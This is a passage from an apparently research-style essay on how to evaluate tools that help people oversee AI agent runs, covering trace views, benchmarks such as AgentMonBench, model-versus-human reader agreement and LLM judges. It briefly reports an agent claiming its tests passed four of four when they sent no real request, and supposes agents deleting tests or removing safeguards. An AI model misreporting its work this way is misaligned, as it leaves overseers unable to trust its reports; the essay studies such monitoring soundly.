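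An overseer can also use the view and the log together, reading the view first and opening the log only if the view has no answer. Sonnet's calls cost about 3.5 cents each with the view and 20 cents with the raw tail. For an overseer's assistant, trying the view first is therefore cheaper than using the raw tail every time, as long as the view covers more than about 18% of questions. Accuracy can only improve, because the view answers the questions it covers better than the raw tail does, and the rest still go to the raw tail.

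But this only works if the reader notices that the answer is missing. In this respect, a field that seems to answer the question is worse than no field. Sun and colleagues describe an agent that reported its check of a live online service had passed, four tests out of four. The tests had reused a stored response and sent no request to the service. A page with a "tests passed: 4 of 4" field would have been accurate, and most overseers would have checked no further.

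### A task that needs a different statistic

An experiment by Pakhomov and Nijkamp also measured what happens when a tool doesn't keep the right information. They used their system to give a working agent a compact view of its own run instead of the full history. They tested this with a chain of files, each containing a number and the name of the next file. At the end, the agent must report the sum of all the numbers. The view keeps a running total.

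They then changed one rule so that the agent adds the first number, subtracts the second, adds the third, and so on. For three files with the numbers 5, 3 and 8, the answer is now 5 − 3 + 8 = 10. If the agent encounters them in the order 5, 8, 3, the answer is 5 − 8 + 3 = 0. The running total is 16 in both cases, so it doesn't help find the answer.

The table shows how many runs succeeded with the view, with the full history, and with the full history plus an instruction to keep notes at every step:

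| Task | Files | View | Full history | Full history and own notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add every number | 60 | 8/10 | 6/10 | 3/3 |
| Add every number | 120 | 25/30 | 7/30 | 26/30 |
| Alternate adding and subtracting | 60 | 3/10 | 6/10 | 5/5 |
| Alternate adding and subtracting | 120 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 9/10 |

On the alternating task with 60 files, agents succeeded 3 times out of 10 with the view and 6 times out of 10 with the full history. This gap is too small to rank the two, since chance alone would produce one at least as large more than a third of the time (p ≈ 0.37). The results are clearer at 120 files, where the view has a large lead on the ordinary sum but none on the alternating task. The alternating task could still be done at that size, since agents that kept their own notes succeeded 9 times out of 10.

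The running total also accounts for most of the view's success on the original task. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp removed it and left every individual number visible, the agent succeeded in only 4 of 10 runs. A separate fifteen-line script that kept a running total and showed the agent its last five steps succeeded in 10 of 10 at $0.67 per run, while the full system cost between $1.59 and $1.93 per run at this length. This is the "arbitrarily cheap" problem in practice, because the cheapest good tool for a test that only checks a sum is one that only keeps a sum.

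The reader in these experiments is an agent continuing its own work, rather than an overseer or a proxy for one, but the mechanism is the same. Coverage depends on the task as well as the tool, and here a one-line change to the task removed it. The paper presents this result as a limit of its system, and it is the best evidence in the paper that the condition on schema coverage matters.

### Questions from outside the schema

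AgentMonBench, Sun and colleagues' benchmark on finding decisions that a user should check, differs in that none of its questions asks for a field that a view prints by name. The questions come from three sources, with 100 examples from each.

For the part called SpecGAP, the researchers took software projects with detailed requirements documents and deleted a few requirements from each document, 484 in total, without changing the code. The model has to find behaviour that the code implements but the document no longer mentions. One deleted requirement, for instance, was the rule for scoring unanswered questions in an evaluation, and the choice of rule can reverse the ranking of the systems tested.

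SilentSwap keeps the document and changes the code. Each project contains five altered behaviours, and all of its existing tests still pass. In one example, a scoring function that required an exact match now accepts answers with a similar meaning. Each alteration has its own test, which passes on the original code and fails on the altered code. The researchers ran each test with and without the other four alterations to make sure that the failure came from the intended change.

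FeedbackTrace consists of real coding sessions in which users later objected to something the agent did. They corrected the agent, rejected its approach, reported a failure or revised a requirement in response to what it did, and the researchers traced each objection back to the decision behind it. Of the three sets, this one is closest to an overseer's real questions, because the objections came from users who were working with an agent and cared enough to complain.

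This approach takes far more work than COMPREHEND's automatic answer key. Language models helped build all three parts, and people reviewed the results. For FeedbackTrace, the reviewers kept the model's choice of evidence in only 64 of the 100 sessions and reworded the description of the decision in all 100. Two independent reviewers agreed on 93 of the 100 sessions.

The tool under test is the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. A program with no language model groups related pieces of code or trace into behaviours and links them to each other. For a trace, each behaviour consists of a user's demand, the agent's actions and its response. The researchers compared eight models working from the graph's views with the same models working from the original trace, or reading and searching the original code. The table shows how much the models' scores changed, on a scale from 0 to 1:

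| Part | What the model must do | Scored by | Range across models | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Identify the missing requirement | Model judges | −0.004 to +0.117 | +0.06 |
| SpecGAP | Locate the code for it | Fixed rule | +0.010 to +0.189 | +0.10 |
| SilentSwap | Describe the altered behaviour | Model judges | 0 to +0.045 | +0.03 |
| SilentSwap | Locate the altered code | Fixed rule | +0.052 to +0.230 | +0.15 |
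| FeedbackTrace | Identify the decision to check | Model judges | −0.005 to +0.102 | +0.05 |
| FeedbackTrace | Cite at least one correct piece of evidence | Fixed rule | +0.03 to +0.12 | +0.06 |

The graph usually helps, but its effect on real user objections is small for some models. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for identifying the decision rose from 0.480 to 0.493, a gain of about one session in a hundred, while GPT-5.6 Terra's fell from 0.513 to 0.508. Claude Sonnet 5 gained the most, from 0.378 to 0.480. The largest gains in the table are for locating altered code, where GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 0.464 to 0.671 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 0.262 to 0.492.

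So the graph is better at helping a model find the relevant evidence than at helping it understand that evidence. Sun and colleagues examined the failures of three models on FeedbackTrace. Each failed on 55 to 66 of the 100 sessions, depending on the model and the judge, and the relevant evidence was in the view in every failure.

COMPREHEND's page and the graph cover questions in different ways. The page prints the answer, which the reader only has to copy. The graph includes the evidence, but the reader still has to recognize that, say, deleting saved files during a clean-up conflicts with an earlier instruction to keep them. A developer who counts both as "covered" and uses COMPREHEND's advantage of 0.39 in the break-even formula will badly overestimate the benefit of a tool like the graph.

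### What AgentMonBench doesn't settle

The same team built the graph and the benchmark, so co-design is still possible in a weaker form. One sign is that the SpecGAP instructions tell every model to establish the condition, operation and observable result of each undocumented behaviour, and the graph sorts code into conditions, operations and results. The models without the graph work from material that isn't already arranged that way.

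SilentSwap's link to the tool is easier to measure. Every alteration in SilentSwap affects a behaviour that the requirements document describes. Before a model starts reading, the graph's software ranks the project's files by how well they match that document, and it later shows matching passages next to the code. When Sun and colleagues switched this guidance off for three models, the models' scores for locating the alterations fell by 0.15 to 0.21, which put all three below their scores without the graph.

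Comparing code with its requirements is sensible for an oversight tool, so this isn't a flaw in the graph. But the size of the gain depends on a design choice in the benchmark. SilentSwap alters only behaviour that the document covers, and the guidance would be much less useful for alterations to behaviour the document leaves out.

Model judges produce half of the measures in the table, including those that come closest to testing whether the model understood the decision. The two judges' scores for identifying the decision in FeedbackTrace differed by 0.095 on average, about twice the average gain from the graph. But the judges agreed for all eight models on whether the graph raised or lowered the score. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size, unless the judges share a bias towards one kind of answer.

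User objections are also an incomplete record of what overseers need, because people can only object to what they notice. In the payment repair, a developer who believed the message that all tests passed would not have objected, and the session would not have entered the dataset. FeedbackTrace also covers only Python projects, and only sessions in which the researchers found exactly one decision worth checking. Real runs may contain several such decisions, or none.

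### Better questions and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to have outsiders write the questions before they see the schema. The 1998 government evaluation similarly kept its questions from the teams whose summaries it tested. The outsiders need to know enough about the agent's work to ask sensible questions, and someone then has to find the answers in the trace, because there will be no program to compute many of them. With traces as long as COMPREHEND's, finding the answers is most of the work. Developers of different tools could save some of this work by exchanging questions, although both tools would first need to be able to read the same logs.

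Measuring coverage alone takes much less work. A developer could collect 100 questions from people who haven't seen the page and have someone outside the team mark which ones its fields can answer. This needs no answer key or reader. If the fields can answer 65 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval for coverage runs from about 55% to 74%, and its lower end is just above the illustrative break-even point of 0.55. Ten questions each from ten people would be less informative than one question each from 100 people, because one person's questions tend to resemble each other. Even a rough figure would be far better than none, and a few days' work might be enough to get one.

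Developers could also log the questions that real overseers ask, for example in the search box or chat window of a tool already in use. These questions reflect what people want to know while they work, which an invited outsider has to imagine. However, logging them raises privacy concerns. Pakhomov and Nijkamp withheld their twelve real logs because they recorded personal working sessions, and a record of what people asked about such sessions would be equally sensitive. The tool also affects which questions get logged, because people stop asking questions it never answers and don't ask about events it hides.

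Another option is to hold back whole types of question until the schema is final, because holding back new examples of familiar types isn't enough. Pakhomov and Nijkamp kept three randomly generated versions of the summing task out of development, and the agent with the view succeeded in five of six attempts on them. It lost its advantage on the alternating task, which was a new type.

Each held-out question type works as a test only once, because developers who see a failure will fix it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also tried files that gave the numbers in ordinary sentences. Their standard parser scored 0 over three runs. They then wrote a new pattern while looking at the three sentence templates, and it scored 1.0. The tool had improved, but they could no longer use those sentences to test how it would handle an unfamiliar format. A developer therefore needs a steady supply of new question types,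 preferably written by somebody else.

Finally, a test can include questions whose answers aren't on the page. The correct reply is that the page doesn't show the information, and a reader that invents an answer loses points. These questions test whether the reader can tell when it needs to open the log, which is necessary for the combination of page and log to work. A developer can easily create them by deleting a field from the page and asking for it anyway, much as SpecGAP deletes requirements from a document.

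A reader that always replies "not shown" would get all of these questions right, so the test has to report separately how often a reader answers when it can and how often it answers when it shouldn't. Sun and colleagues measured both rates for three models by adding 50 sessions with nothing worth reporting to 50 that contained a decision to check. With the graph, GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alert in 94% of the sessions with such a decision, but also in 84% of those without one. For GLM-5.3, the rates were 54% and 16%. The first rate alone would make Luna look like much the better monitor, although it raised an alert in 89 of the 100 sessions.

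## How a model reads differently from a person

Better questions would not change who answers them. The readers in COMPREHEND are models, while the page they read is meant for people.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp's observer page is a web page. A person can follow its links to the log, search it, leave it and come back later. They can also see how far into the log the page reaches and how many damaged lines the parser found. The reading model gets a text version, once. These differences don't all bias the test in the same direction:

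| | Model in COMPREHEND | Person with the page | Likely bias in the model's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to the log | Cannot follow them | Can check anything the page leaves out | Underrates the page |
| Attention | Doesn't tire from one session to the next | Skims, and tires over a long day | Overrates the page |
| Questions | Receives a list | Has to think of them | Overrates the page |
| Raw log | Gets the last 100,000 characters | Can search the whole file | Exaggerates the page's lead |

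Nobody can work out the net effect without testing people.

Models also misread pages in their own ways. In the summing task described earlier, the agent with the compact view failed on 5 of 30 long runs. The view showed the correct total each time, but the model then added the last file's number again, apparently because the wording left it unclear whether the total already included that number. Pakhomov and Nijkamp reworded the line to make clear that it did, and all five runs succeeded when repeated. A person might have misread the old wording too, but a team that improves a page by studying a model's mistakes will fix the ambiguities that confuse the model and may miss others that confuse people.

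### How people use traces

*From Watching to Steering* reports interviews with eight software engineers, two product managers and two designers, all regular users of coding agents. Most looked through the agent's work after it finished, though some followed it step by step when a task was risky or ambiguous. They distrusted the agent's own summaries because these often describe actions without evidence that they happened, and they preferred views built from recorded actions.

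COMPREHEND rewards readers for copying from the page, so it cannot reward this kind of distrust, even when the distrust is good oversight. For example, a developer who sees "all tests pass" in the payment repair might refuse to believe it and open the log.

There is some evidence that structured views help people. *From Watching to Steering* also includes a controlled study in which people understood runs and diagnosed errors better with the interactive diagram than with conventional logs. In *Graph of Trace* (2026), experts gave a live graph of a scientific agent's work an average of 4.43 for interpretability, and rated usability at 2.51 when they had to rely on raw dialogues, logs and source code. These ratings are for different qualities, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much the graph helped. They are also opinions, like the ratings in Suh and colleagues' study.

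*Graphectory Viewer* (2026) describes a study in which five participants searched sets of 25 traces for particular features, such as a command repeated at least 20 times or a tool result longer than 20,000 characters. Each person did the same five tasks with a graph viewer and a command-line viewer, using a different set of traces for each. These tasks are easy to score because they have clear answers, but most involve counting or measuring, which a short script does better than a reader. A model that could run such a script would do well with either viewer, so its score wouldn't help predict which one people find easier.

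Researchers have to give a model and people the same task to find out whether the model's results predict people's. The closest evidence comes from research on explaining machine-learning models' decisions.

### Scoring well without the explanation

Suppose a program sorts short biographies by occupation, and a researcher has a method for explaining its decisions. The explanations have high *simulatability* if they let a reader predict what the program will output for new biographies. The reader has to predict the program's mistakes as well as its correct answers. An overseer has a similar job, because they need to work out what the agent did, which may differ from what it should have done.

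Researchers originally tested simulatability with people, but this is expensive, so some now use language models instead. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended one such automated test, ConSim. They gave each reading model a description of a classification task and, in some conditions, explanations, examples of the classifier's decisions, or both. The model then predicted the classifier's output for new texts. The explanations were either general concepts that the classifier appeared to use, the words that most influenced a decision, or reasons written out in sentences.

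In one control condition, the readers received only the task description and the class names, without examples or explanations, and still scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

That is higher than it sounds, because of how Poché and colleagues chose the test texts. The classifier had labelled half of them correctly and half incorrectly. A reader that ignores the classifier and always gives the correct label will match it on the first half and miss every text in the second, for a score of 0.5. In general:

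score = 0.5 × share of correct decisions matched + 0.5 × share of errors matched

Matching every correct decision contributes only 0.5. To reach 0.7, the reader must get the other 0.2 from the errors, so it must match at least 40% of them (0.2 ÷ 0.5). If it matches only 90% of the correct decisions, it must match 50% of the errors.

The readers therefore predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without having seen any of its decisions, probably because the same texts mislead both the readers and the classifier. If a surgeon's biography is mostly about general practice, for example, a classifier and a language model may both misclassify the surgeon as a physician.

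Adding explanations changed little. For the main reader, explanations based on concepts and on influential words produced statistically significant gains, but the gains were small compared with the variation between settings. The content of the explanations also seemed to matter little. In a test where the classes were dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated dentists with teeth and dental degrees, while another listed scholarship and professorships as a concept that counted against "dentist", yet both averaged 0.712. Explanations helped more where the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

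Poché and colleagues conclude that the readers mostly solve the classification task themselves, though they note that their results don't prove the explanations went unused. The four readers were small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and didn't use extended reasoning. A larger model might make better use of an explanation, but it would also have learned more about the subject and would need the explanation less.

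ConSim's remedy is to hide the class names. The labels become "Class_1", "Class_2" and so on, and the reader has to work out what they stand for from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues tested this with an explanation that deliberately left out how the classifier reaches its decisions and only linked each label to its original name, such as "surgeon". It scored higher than every real explanation method in all the conditions with hidden names, because it gave readers the names they were missing. Banning the original names from explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a synonym or a description can reveal the class just as well.

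### The same controls for agent runs

Both problems can arise when a model reads a view of an agent run, and both have a fairly cheap control.

A *no-trace reader* receives the questions and whatever the overseer knew beforehand, such as the original request and the project's list of files, but nothing from the run. Its score shows how much a reader can guess without seeing the run. In COMPREHEND, answering "none" to every question about unanswered tool calls contributes 0.157 of the overall score. Naming the command line as the most-used tool would probably add a little to that. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's three conditions all include text from the run, so the full no-trace score is unknown.

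With that score, a developer can calculate how much of the remaining room for improvement a view fills:

share of possible gain = (score with view − no-trace score) ÷ (1 − no-trace score)

If the no-trace reader scored 0.30, for example, Sonnet's 0.871 with the view would represent 82% of the possible gain over that score, and its 0.479 with the raw tail would represent 26%. The view's score is 1.8 times the raw tail's, but its share of the possible gain would be 3.2 times as large. The control would favour the view in this example, but it would count against a view that scored barely above the no-trace reader.

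The choice of runs also matters. A reader that knows only the request in the payment repair will probably guess that the agent kept all the tests, and for most runs it would be right. Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases where the classifier was wrong. For agent runs, the equivalent is to include extra runs in which the agent did something surprising. If the agent deleted a test in half of the runs, always guessing that it kept them all would score only 0.5.

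Hiding names is a poor fit for oversight. Renaming every file would stop a reader from guessing `payment.py`, but it would also hide that `test_payment.py` is a test, which the developer needs to notice.

An *answer-only view* contains the answers and no supporting evidence. It serves as a control for agent runs, as the empty explanation did for classifiers. The previous section described one for COMPREHEND's six facts, but the control is more useful when a question calls for judgement. Suppose a tool prints its own verdict, "The agent removed a safeguard", at the top of the page, and the test asks whether the agent removed a safeguard. A model would get full marks from that sentence alone, but a developer would also want to know which safeguard, whether there was a good reason to remove it, and where to check. If the verdict alone scores as well as the full page, the test doesn't measure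 what the rest of the page adds.

One way to discourage readers from copying a page's verdict is to make them cite the record that supports their answer. Putting a false verdict on some pages and leaving the evidence intact tests for copying. A reader that only copies verdicts will repeat all the false ones, so the share it corrects shows whether it uses the evidence. The same test would work with people, who may be just as inclined to accept a confidently stated verdict.

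Poché and colleagues also recommend using several reading models to guard against the quirks of any one. In their study, explanations usually produced small gains, but one of the four models, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the reverse. The other three, however, gave the same prediction about 85% of the time. They therefore provide much less information than three independent readers would, and their agreement is weak evidence that people would agree with them.

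### People and models on the same prediction task

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) compared models with people directly. In its test, a model answers a question and explains its answer, and a reader uses the explanation to predict the model's answers to related questions. For example, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich was hard to find in Casablanca and explained that pork is not commonly eaten in Morocco. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it gave the opposite answer.

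Three people judged each related question, and the researchers asked GPT-3 and GPT-4 to do the same. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa for two tasks, general-knowledge questions and predicting which of two replies people prefer:

| Agreement between | General knowledge | Preferred replies |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.504 | 0.265 |
| A person and GPT-4 | 0.486 | 0.296 |
| A person and GPT-3 | 0.339 | 0.058 |

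GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, which is about the most we can expect from a substitute for one reader. On the second task, however, two people barely agreed, so matching human agreement there is a low standard. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 instead of people for the preference task and kept human readers for the general-knowledge questions.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, got a less encouraging result on questions from the same general-knowledge collection. Their 28 volunteers saw a "robot's" answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a follow-up, first without the robot's explanation and then with it. A model's predictions matched theirs 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. If the model and the volunteers each predicted yes half the time, they would agree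 50% of the time by chance, and the kappas would be only about 0.20 and 0.18.

The difference between the studies probably comes largely from their instructions. Chen and colleagues' participants had to pass a qualifying test and then decide whether an explanation logically implied an answer. Hong and Roth's volunteers simply guessed what the robot would say. People who follow an explicit rule should be easier to imitate than people who use their own judgement. Asking which files a page lists is closer to the first task, and asking whether to stop a run is closer to the second. A model that agrees with people about which files are listed may therefore still disagree with them about whether to stop the run.

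Explanations also helped models more than people. People's accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634, about 14 more correct answers out of 700. The stronger of two reading models gained about 0.15 on average, and the weaker about 0.31. The comparison isn't exact, because the people saw only a subset of the material, with explanations from a single model. The reading models could also decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from answering more often. Still, a developer who had tested the explanations only on models would have expected them to help people far more than Hong and Roth found.

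The participants' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, much more than their accuracy did. Some changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the follow-up question. A proxy reader's accuracy score would not reveal this effect. The effect is serious for oversight because a developer who feels sure about a run has less reason to open the log.

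Asking people what they think of an explanation is also no substitute for testing how well they can predict from it. Chen and colleagues had people rate how plausible explanations were, and compared the ratings with how often readers' predictions were right. The correlation was about 0.02, essentially zero. Disagreement among the raters doesn't explain this, since their ratings correlated with each other at about 0.38. This is another reason to be cautious about the expert ratings of trace viewers.

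### When models play the customer

Some of the largest comparisons between models and people come from tests of customer-service agents. In the benchmark τ-bench, an agent with access to a customer database handles airline and retail requests, and a language model normally plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced that model with 451 people on the benchmark's 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated customers.

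The simulated customers made the agent's work easier. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Models tended to state all the details of a request at the start, while people gave them a few at a time. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and only 1% were short, compared with 29%. People were also more likely to complain when something went wrong.

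Zhou and colleagues then compared GPT-5.1's ratings of conversations with ratings by the people who had taken part in them. The model's ratings of how human the agent seemed were higher by 55% of the scale, and its overall ratings by 18%. It also gave much higher ratings for whether the customer would use the agent again, but slightly lower ones for whether the agent had completed the task. Subtracting a fixed amount from every rating would therefore not correct the bias.

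τ-bench's automatic check matched people's views no better. It counts a task as completed if the database ends up in the expected state. Customers judged that 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check were successful, and that a third of those that passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful. Faults that later audits found in the benchmark may explain some of the mismatch. Still, a programmatic check can give the same result every time without measuring what users care about.

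Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar comparison with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first kept the agent the same and varied the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, so a developer could mistake the effect of a different simulated customer for an improvement in the agent.

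The comparison with people used 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent had failed in all five attempts with a simulated customer to tasks it had always completed. This selection made the average success rate with simulated customers 50%. The average with people from the United States was close to that, at 45.2%, but the rates at individual levels differed by 15.1 percentage points on average. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had always failed with simulated customers, and 39.0% of the time on those with a simulated success rate of 60%.

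Chance accounts for some of this. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time will fail five attempts in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), which makes the task look harder than it is. New attempts on the tasks that looked hardest would therefore go better on average, whether the customer is simulated or human.

This explanation doesn't cover the differences between groups of people, who worked from the same pool of tasks. The simulated customer was a better substitute for some groups than for others. With white Americans who spoke Standard American English, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time, and the average gap from the simulated rates was 11.7 points. With Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English, the success rate was 39.4% and the gap was 20.3 points. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the gap was 15.6 points in Kenya, 17.6 in Nigeria and 18.9 in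 India.

The reasons for failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed simulated conversations and 45 failed conversations with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the failures with people, which more often involved misunderstandings and incomplete instructions from the customer. A developer working from the simulated failures would focus on the agent's execution and overlook much of the trouble real customers have explaining their requests.

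### From customers to readers

Some of these findings don't apply to proxy readers. A simulated customer talks to the agent, so its politeness and completeness affect whether the agent succeeds, whereas a proxy reader only reads what has already happened. Also, the participants followed a script to play customers, while an overseer is often a developer who wrote the original request and will be affected by the result.

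The ratings are more relevant because GPT-5.1 was reading conversations it had not taken part in, much as a proxy reader does. A favourable bias is unlikely to affect questions with a fixed answer, such as which files the agent touched. It is a concern when the questions are about whether the run is going well or whether the agent's reply is good enough. A page could then get a high score from an easily satisfied model even though the developer who made the request is not satisfied.

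Neither study settles whether models *rank* tools as people do. Both held the agent fixed in their main experiments to isolate the effect of the customer, so they could not show whether models overrate polite or fluent agents more than others. With views, the equivalent risk is that a model favours a page with long written summaries over a terse table that people find quicker to use.

Differences between groups of people also matter for oversight tools, though the groups that matter are probably different. A label such as "1 pending call" may be enough for an engineer but mean nothing to a product manager, and the interviews for *From Watching to Steering* included both kinds of user. A model reader produces one score for the page, so a developer who wants to know whether the page works for both groups has to test people from each and report their results separately.

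## Agreement between models and human reviewers on agent runs

In *DMAIC-BENCH*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how often models and human reviewers give the same answers about runs of agents that analyse industrial data. Three experts filled in a questionnaire about 60 packets of material from the runs, and three models then answered the same questionnaire about the same packets.

The agents worked in stages, and each stage depended on a check. For example, a capability index measures how well a production process keeps within its specification limits, but it means little if the process is unstable. An agent that finds instability should stop or switch to another analysis, and its report should draw no conclusions from the index. A check of this kind had failed in 40 of the 60 packets and passed in the other 20. Neither the human nor the model reviewers knew which agent had done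 the work or how the benchmark had scored it.

The models answered the questionnaire by giving verdicts on the agent's work, so they acted as judges rather than proxy readers, although Peng and colleagues call them readers.

### Raw agreement and kappa

One question was whether the agent's report acted on invalid evidence, by drawing a conclusion or recommending an action that the failed check ruled out. The published rates imply these answers from the majority of the experts and from one of the models, DeepSeek-v4-pro:

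| | Experts: yes | Experts: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: yes | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Model: no | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Total | 24 | 36 | 60 |

*Raw agreement* is the share of cases in which both give the same answer, here (21 + 27) ÷ 60, or 80%. Some of this would happen by chance. The experts answered yes for 40% of the packets and the model for 50%. If the two sets of answers had nothing to do with each other, both would be yes for 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of packets and both no for 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, which makes 50% in total. Putting these figures into the formula for Cohen's kappa gives:

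kappa = (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

Chance agreement rises when nearly all the answers are the same, as they were for COMPREHEND's question about unanswered tool calls. Suppose that only three of 60 reports act on invalid evidence, and that a model flags three others instead:

| | Experts: yes | Experts: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: yes | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Model: no | 3 | 54 | 57 |
| Total | 3 | 57 | 60 |

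Raw agreement is 90%, ten points higher than DeepSeek's, but this model found none of the bad reports. The model and the human reviewers each marked 5% of reports as bad, so chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.5%, and kappa is about −0.05. Overseers are likely to see data this lopsided, because serious trouble is rare in most collections of runs.

However, kappa is unstable when there are so few positive cases. If the model had found two of the three bad reports and flagged only one good report, raw agreement would rise to 97%, but kappa would jump to 0.65. Because a difference of two reports would separate a useless model from a fairly good one, a kappa from lopsided data needs a large sample.

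### People as the yardstick

Because experts disagree with each other, no model can agree perfectly with all of them. As in Chen and colleagues' comparison, the standard is how well people agree among themselves, so the table compares the experts' agreement with each other to each model's agreement with their majority. The experts' figures are Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for three or more raters. Raw agreement is in brackets.

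| Question | Experts | GPT-6-astra | DeepSeek-v4-pro | Gemini-3.1-pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the evidence allow the agent to go on? | 0.76 | 0.67 (88%) | 0.26 (67%) | 0.34 (72%) |
| Does the report act on invalid evidence? | 0.72 | 0.53 (75%) | 0.60 (80%) | 0.26 (65%) |
| Was the agent's conduct acceptable, mixed or unacceptable? | 0.68 | 0.42 (65%) | 0.47 (70%) | 0.19 (53%) |

The 0.72 in the second row covers only forbidden conclusions. On whether a report recommended a forbidden action, the experts' kappa was 0.56.

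No model reached the experts' level on any of the three questions. GPT-6-astra came closest on the first question and DeepSeek on the other two. With 60 packets, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly ten points, so the ranking of the models is less certain than the gap between them and the experts.

That distance is probably larger than it appears in the table, because it is easier to agree with a majority than with a single person. Imagine three reviewers who each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, where the correct answer is yes half the time. Any two of them agree 82% of the time, for a kappa of 0.64. The majority of the three is right 97% of the time, because two correct reviewers outvote one who is wrong. A fourth, equally accurate reviewer would agree with that majority 88% of the time, for a kappa of 0.76. So a model that is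 as good as a person should score higher against the majority than people score against each other. Peng and colleagues also caution that the two kinds of kappa in their comparison come from different designs.

### Where the models parted from the experts

The experts found that 18 of the 40 reports with a failed check (45%) acted on invalid evidence. With GPT-6-astra as the judge, the rate would have been 72%, compared with 52% for DeepSeek and 30% for Gemini. Peng and colleagues note that this spread is wider than any difference between the agents in the sample, so the choice of judge could affect the measured rate more than the choice of agent does.

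GPT-6-astra found all 18 bad reports but also flagged 11 of the 22 good ones. Gemini found only seven bad reports and wrongly flagged five good ones. DeepSeek missed three bad reports and flagged six good ones, and its rate looks accurate partly because these errors offset each other. In a group with a larger share of good reports, its false alarms would outnumber its misses by more, and its estimate would be too high.

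The hardest reports to judge were those in which the agent calculated a forbidden index but declined to use it. GPT-6-astra classified almost all of these as acting on invalid evidence. An exploratory follow-up, in which an AI coding tool traced individual results through the reports, shows why they are difficult. In one report, the agent repeated a capability index in a later section but kept the warnings attached and refused to conclude that the process was acceptable. In another, the index first appeared with a proper warning, but the summary omitted the warning and presented the index as a finding about performance. A reviewer can tell these reports apart only by following the index from the analysis to the summary.

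Two of the models were also agents in the benchmark, so they judged some of their own reports. GPT-6-astra agreed with the experts on all four of its own reports and on 73% of the other 56. DeepSeek agreed with them on three of its own seven and on 85% of the other 53. Peng and colleagues decline to interpret these differences, which go in opposite directions and rest on very few reports.

All three models gave the same answer for 34 of the 60 packets, and that answer matched the experts' in 88% of those cases.

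The experts also disagreed with the benchmark's scoring program, which counts any forbidden calculation as an error. The program marked the agent wrong in 32 of the 40 packets with a failed check. In 15 of those 32, the experts considered the agent's conduct acceptable because it had withheld the invalid result or used a valid alternative. A model that matched the program on all 32 would therefore disagree with the experts on nearly half. COMPREHEND's answer key also comes from a program, though a list of files leaves much less room for disagreement.

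### Whether the task succeeded

Most studies of agreement ask a simpler question, which is whether the agent did what it was told.

*HEALTHADMINBENCH* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on hospital paperwork, such as asking an insurer to approve a treatment or appealing a refused claim. Programs check most of the 1,698 subtasks, but GPT-5.4 grades 521 in which the agent's written notes have to meet a rubric. Four people graded 60 of these 521 subtasks without seeing the model's grades, with two people on each subtask. The two people agreed with each other on 56 of the 60 subtasks (93.3%). Of the 120 individual human grades, 112 matched the model's (also 93.3%).

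Bedi and colleagues don't report kappa for this check, but we can calculate it from their counts. They chose 30 subtasks that the model had passed and 30 that it had failed, so chance agreement with the model is exactly 50%, and kappa is 0.87, the best result for a model in any of these studies. Kappa between the two people is also 0.87.

A balanced sample is a good way to find a judge's errors, but ordinary data are rarely balanced. The counts imply that the reviewers rejected the judge's verdict in 2 of 60 reviews where it had passed the agent and in 6 of 60 where it had failed it. This agent's pass rate over all subtasks in the same setting is close to 90%. If the judge passed 90% of subtasks with the same error rates, raw agreement would rise to 96% while kappa would fall to about 0.80, even though the judge would be no better or worse than before.

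Small disagreements also add up over a run. An agent completes a task in this benchmark only if it passes every subtask, and the model grades about four subtasks per task. If agreement on each is 96% and the disagreements are independent, about one task in seven would contain at least one disputed grade.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has the largest sample, 931 runs in which four agents operated Android phones. Two to four graduate students labelled each run as a success or a failure. Any two of them agreed 88.4% of the time on average, and they settled disagreements by discussion. Wang and colleagues then tried six judging methods with five models each. The 30 combinations matched the final labels on 76.4% to 90.9% of runs.

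The best judge's agreement with the final label can't be compared directly with the 88.4% agreement between two annotators, because the final label, like the majority vote in the example above, has had some individual mistakes removed. If the annotators made their mistakes independently, 88.4% agreement implies that each was right about 94% of the time. The best of the 30 judges is slightly below that, and the worst is far below it.

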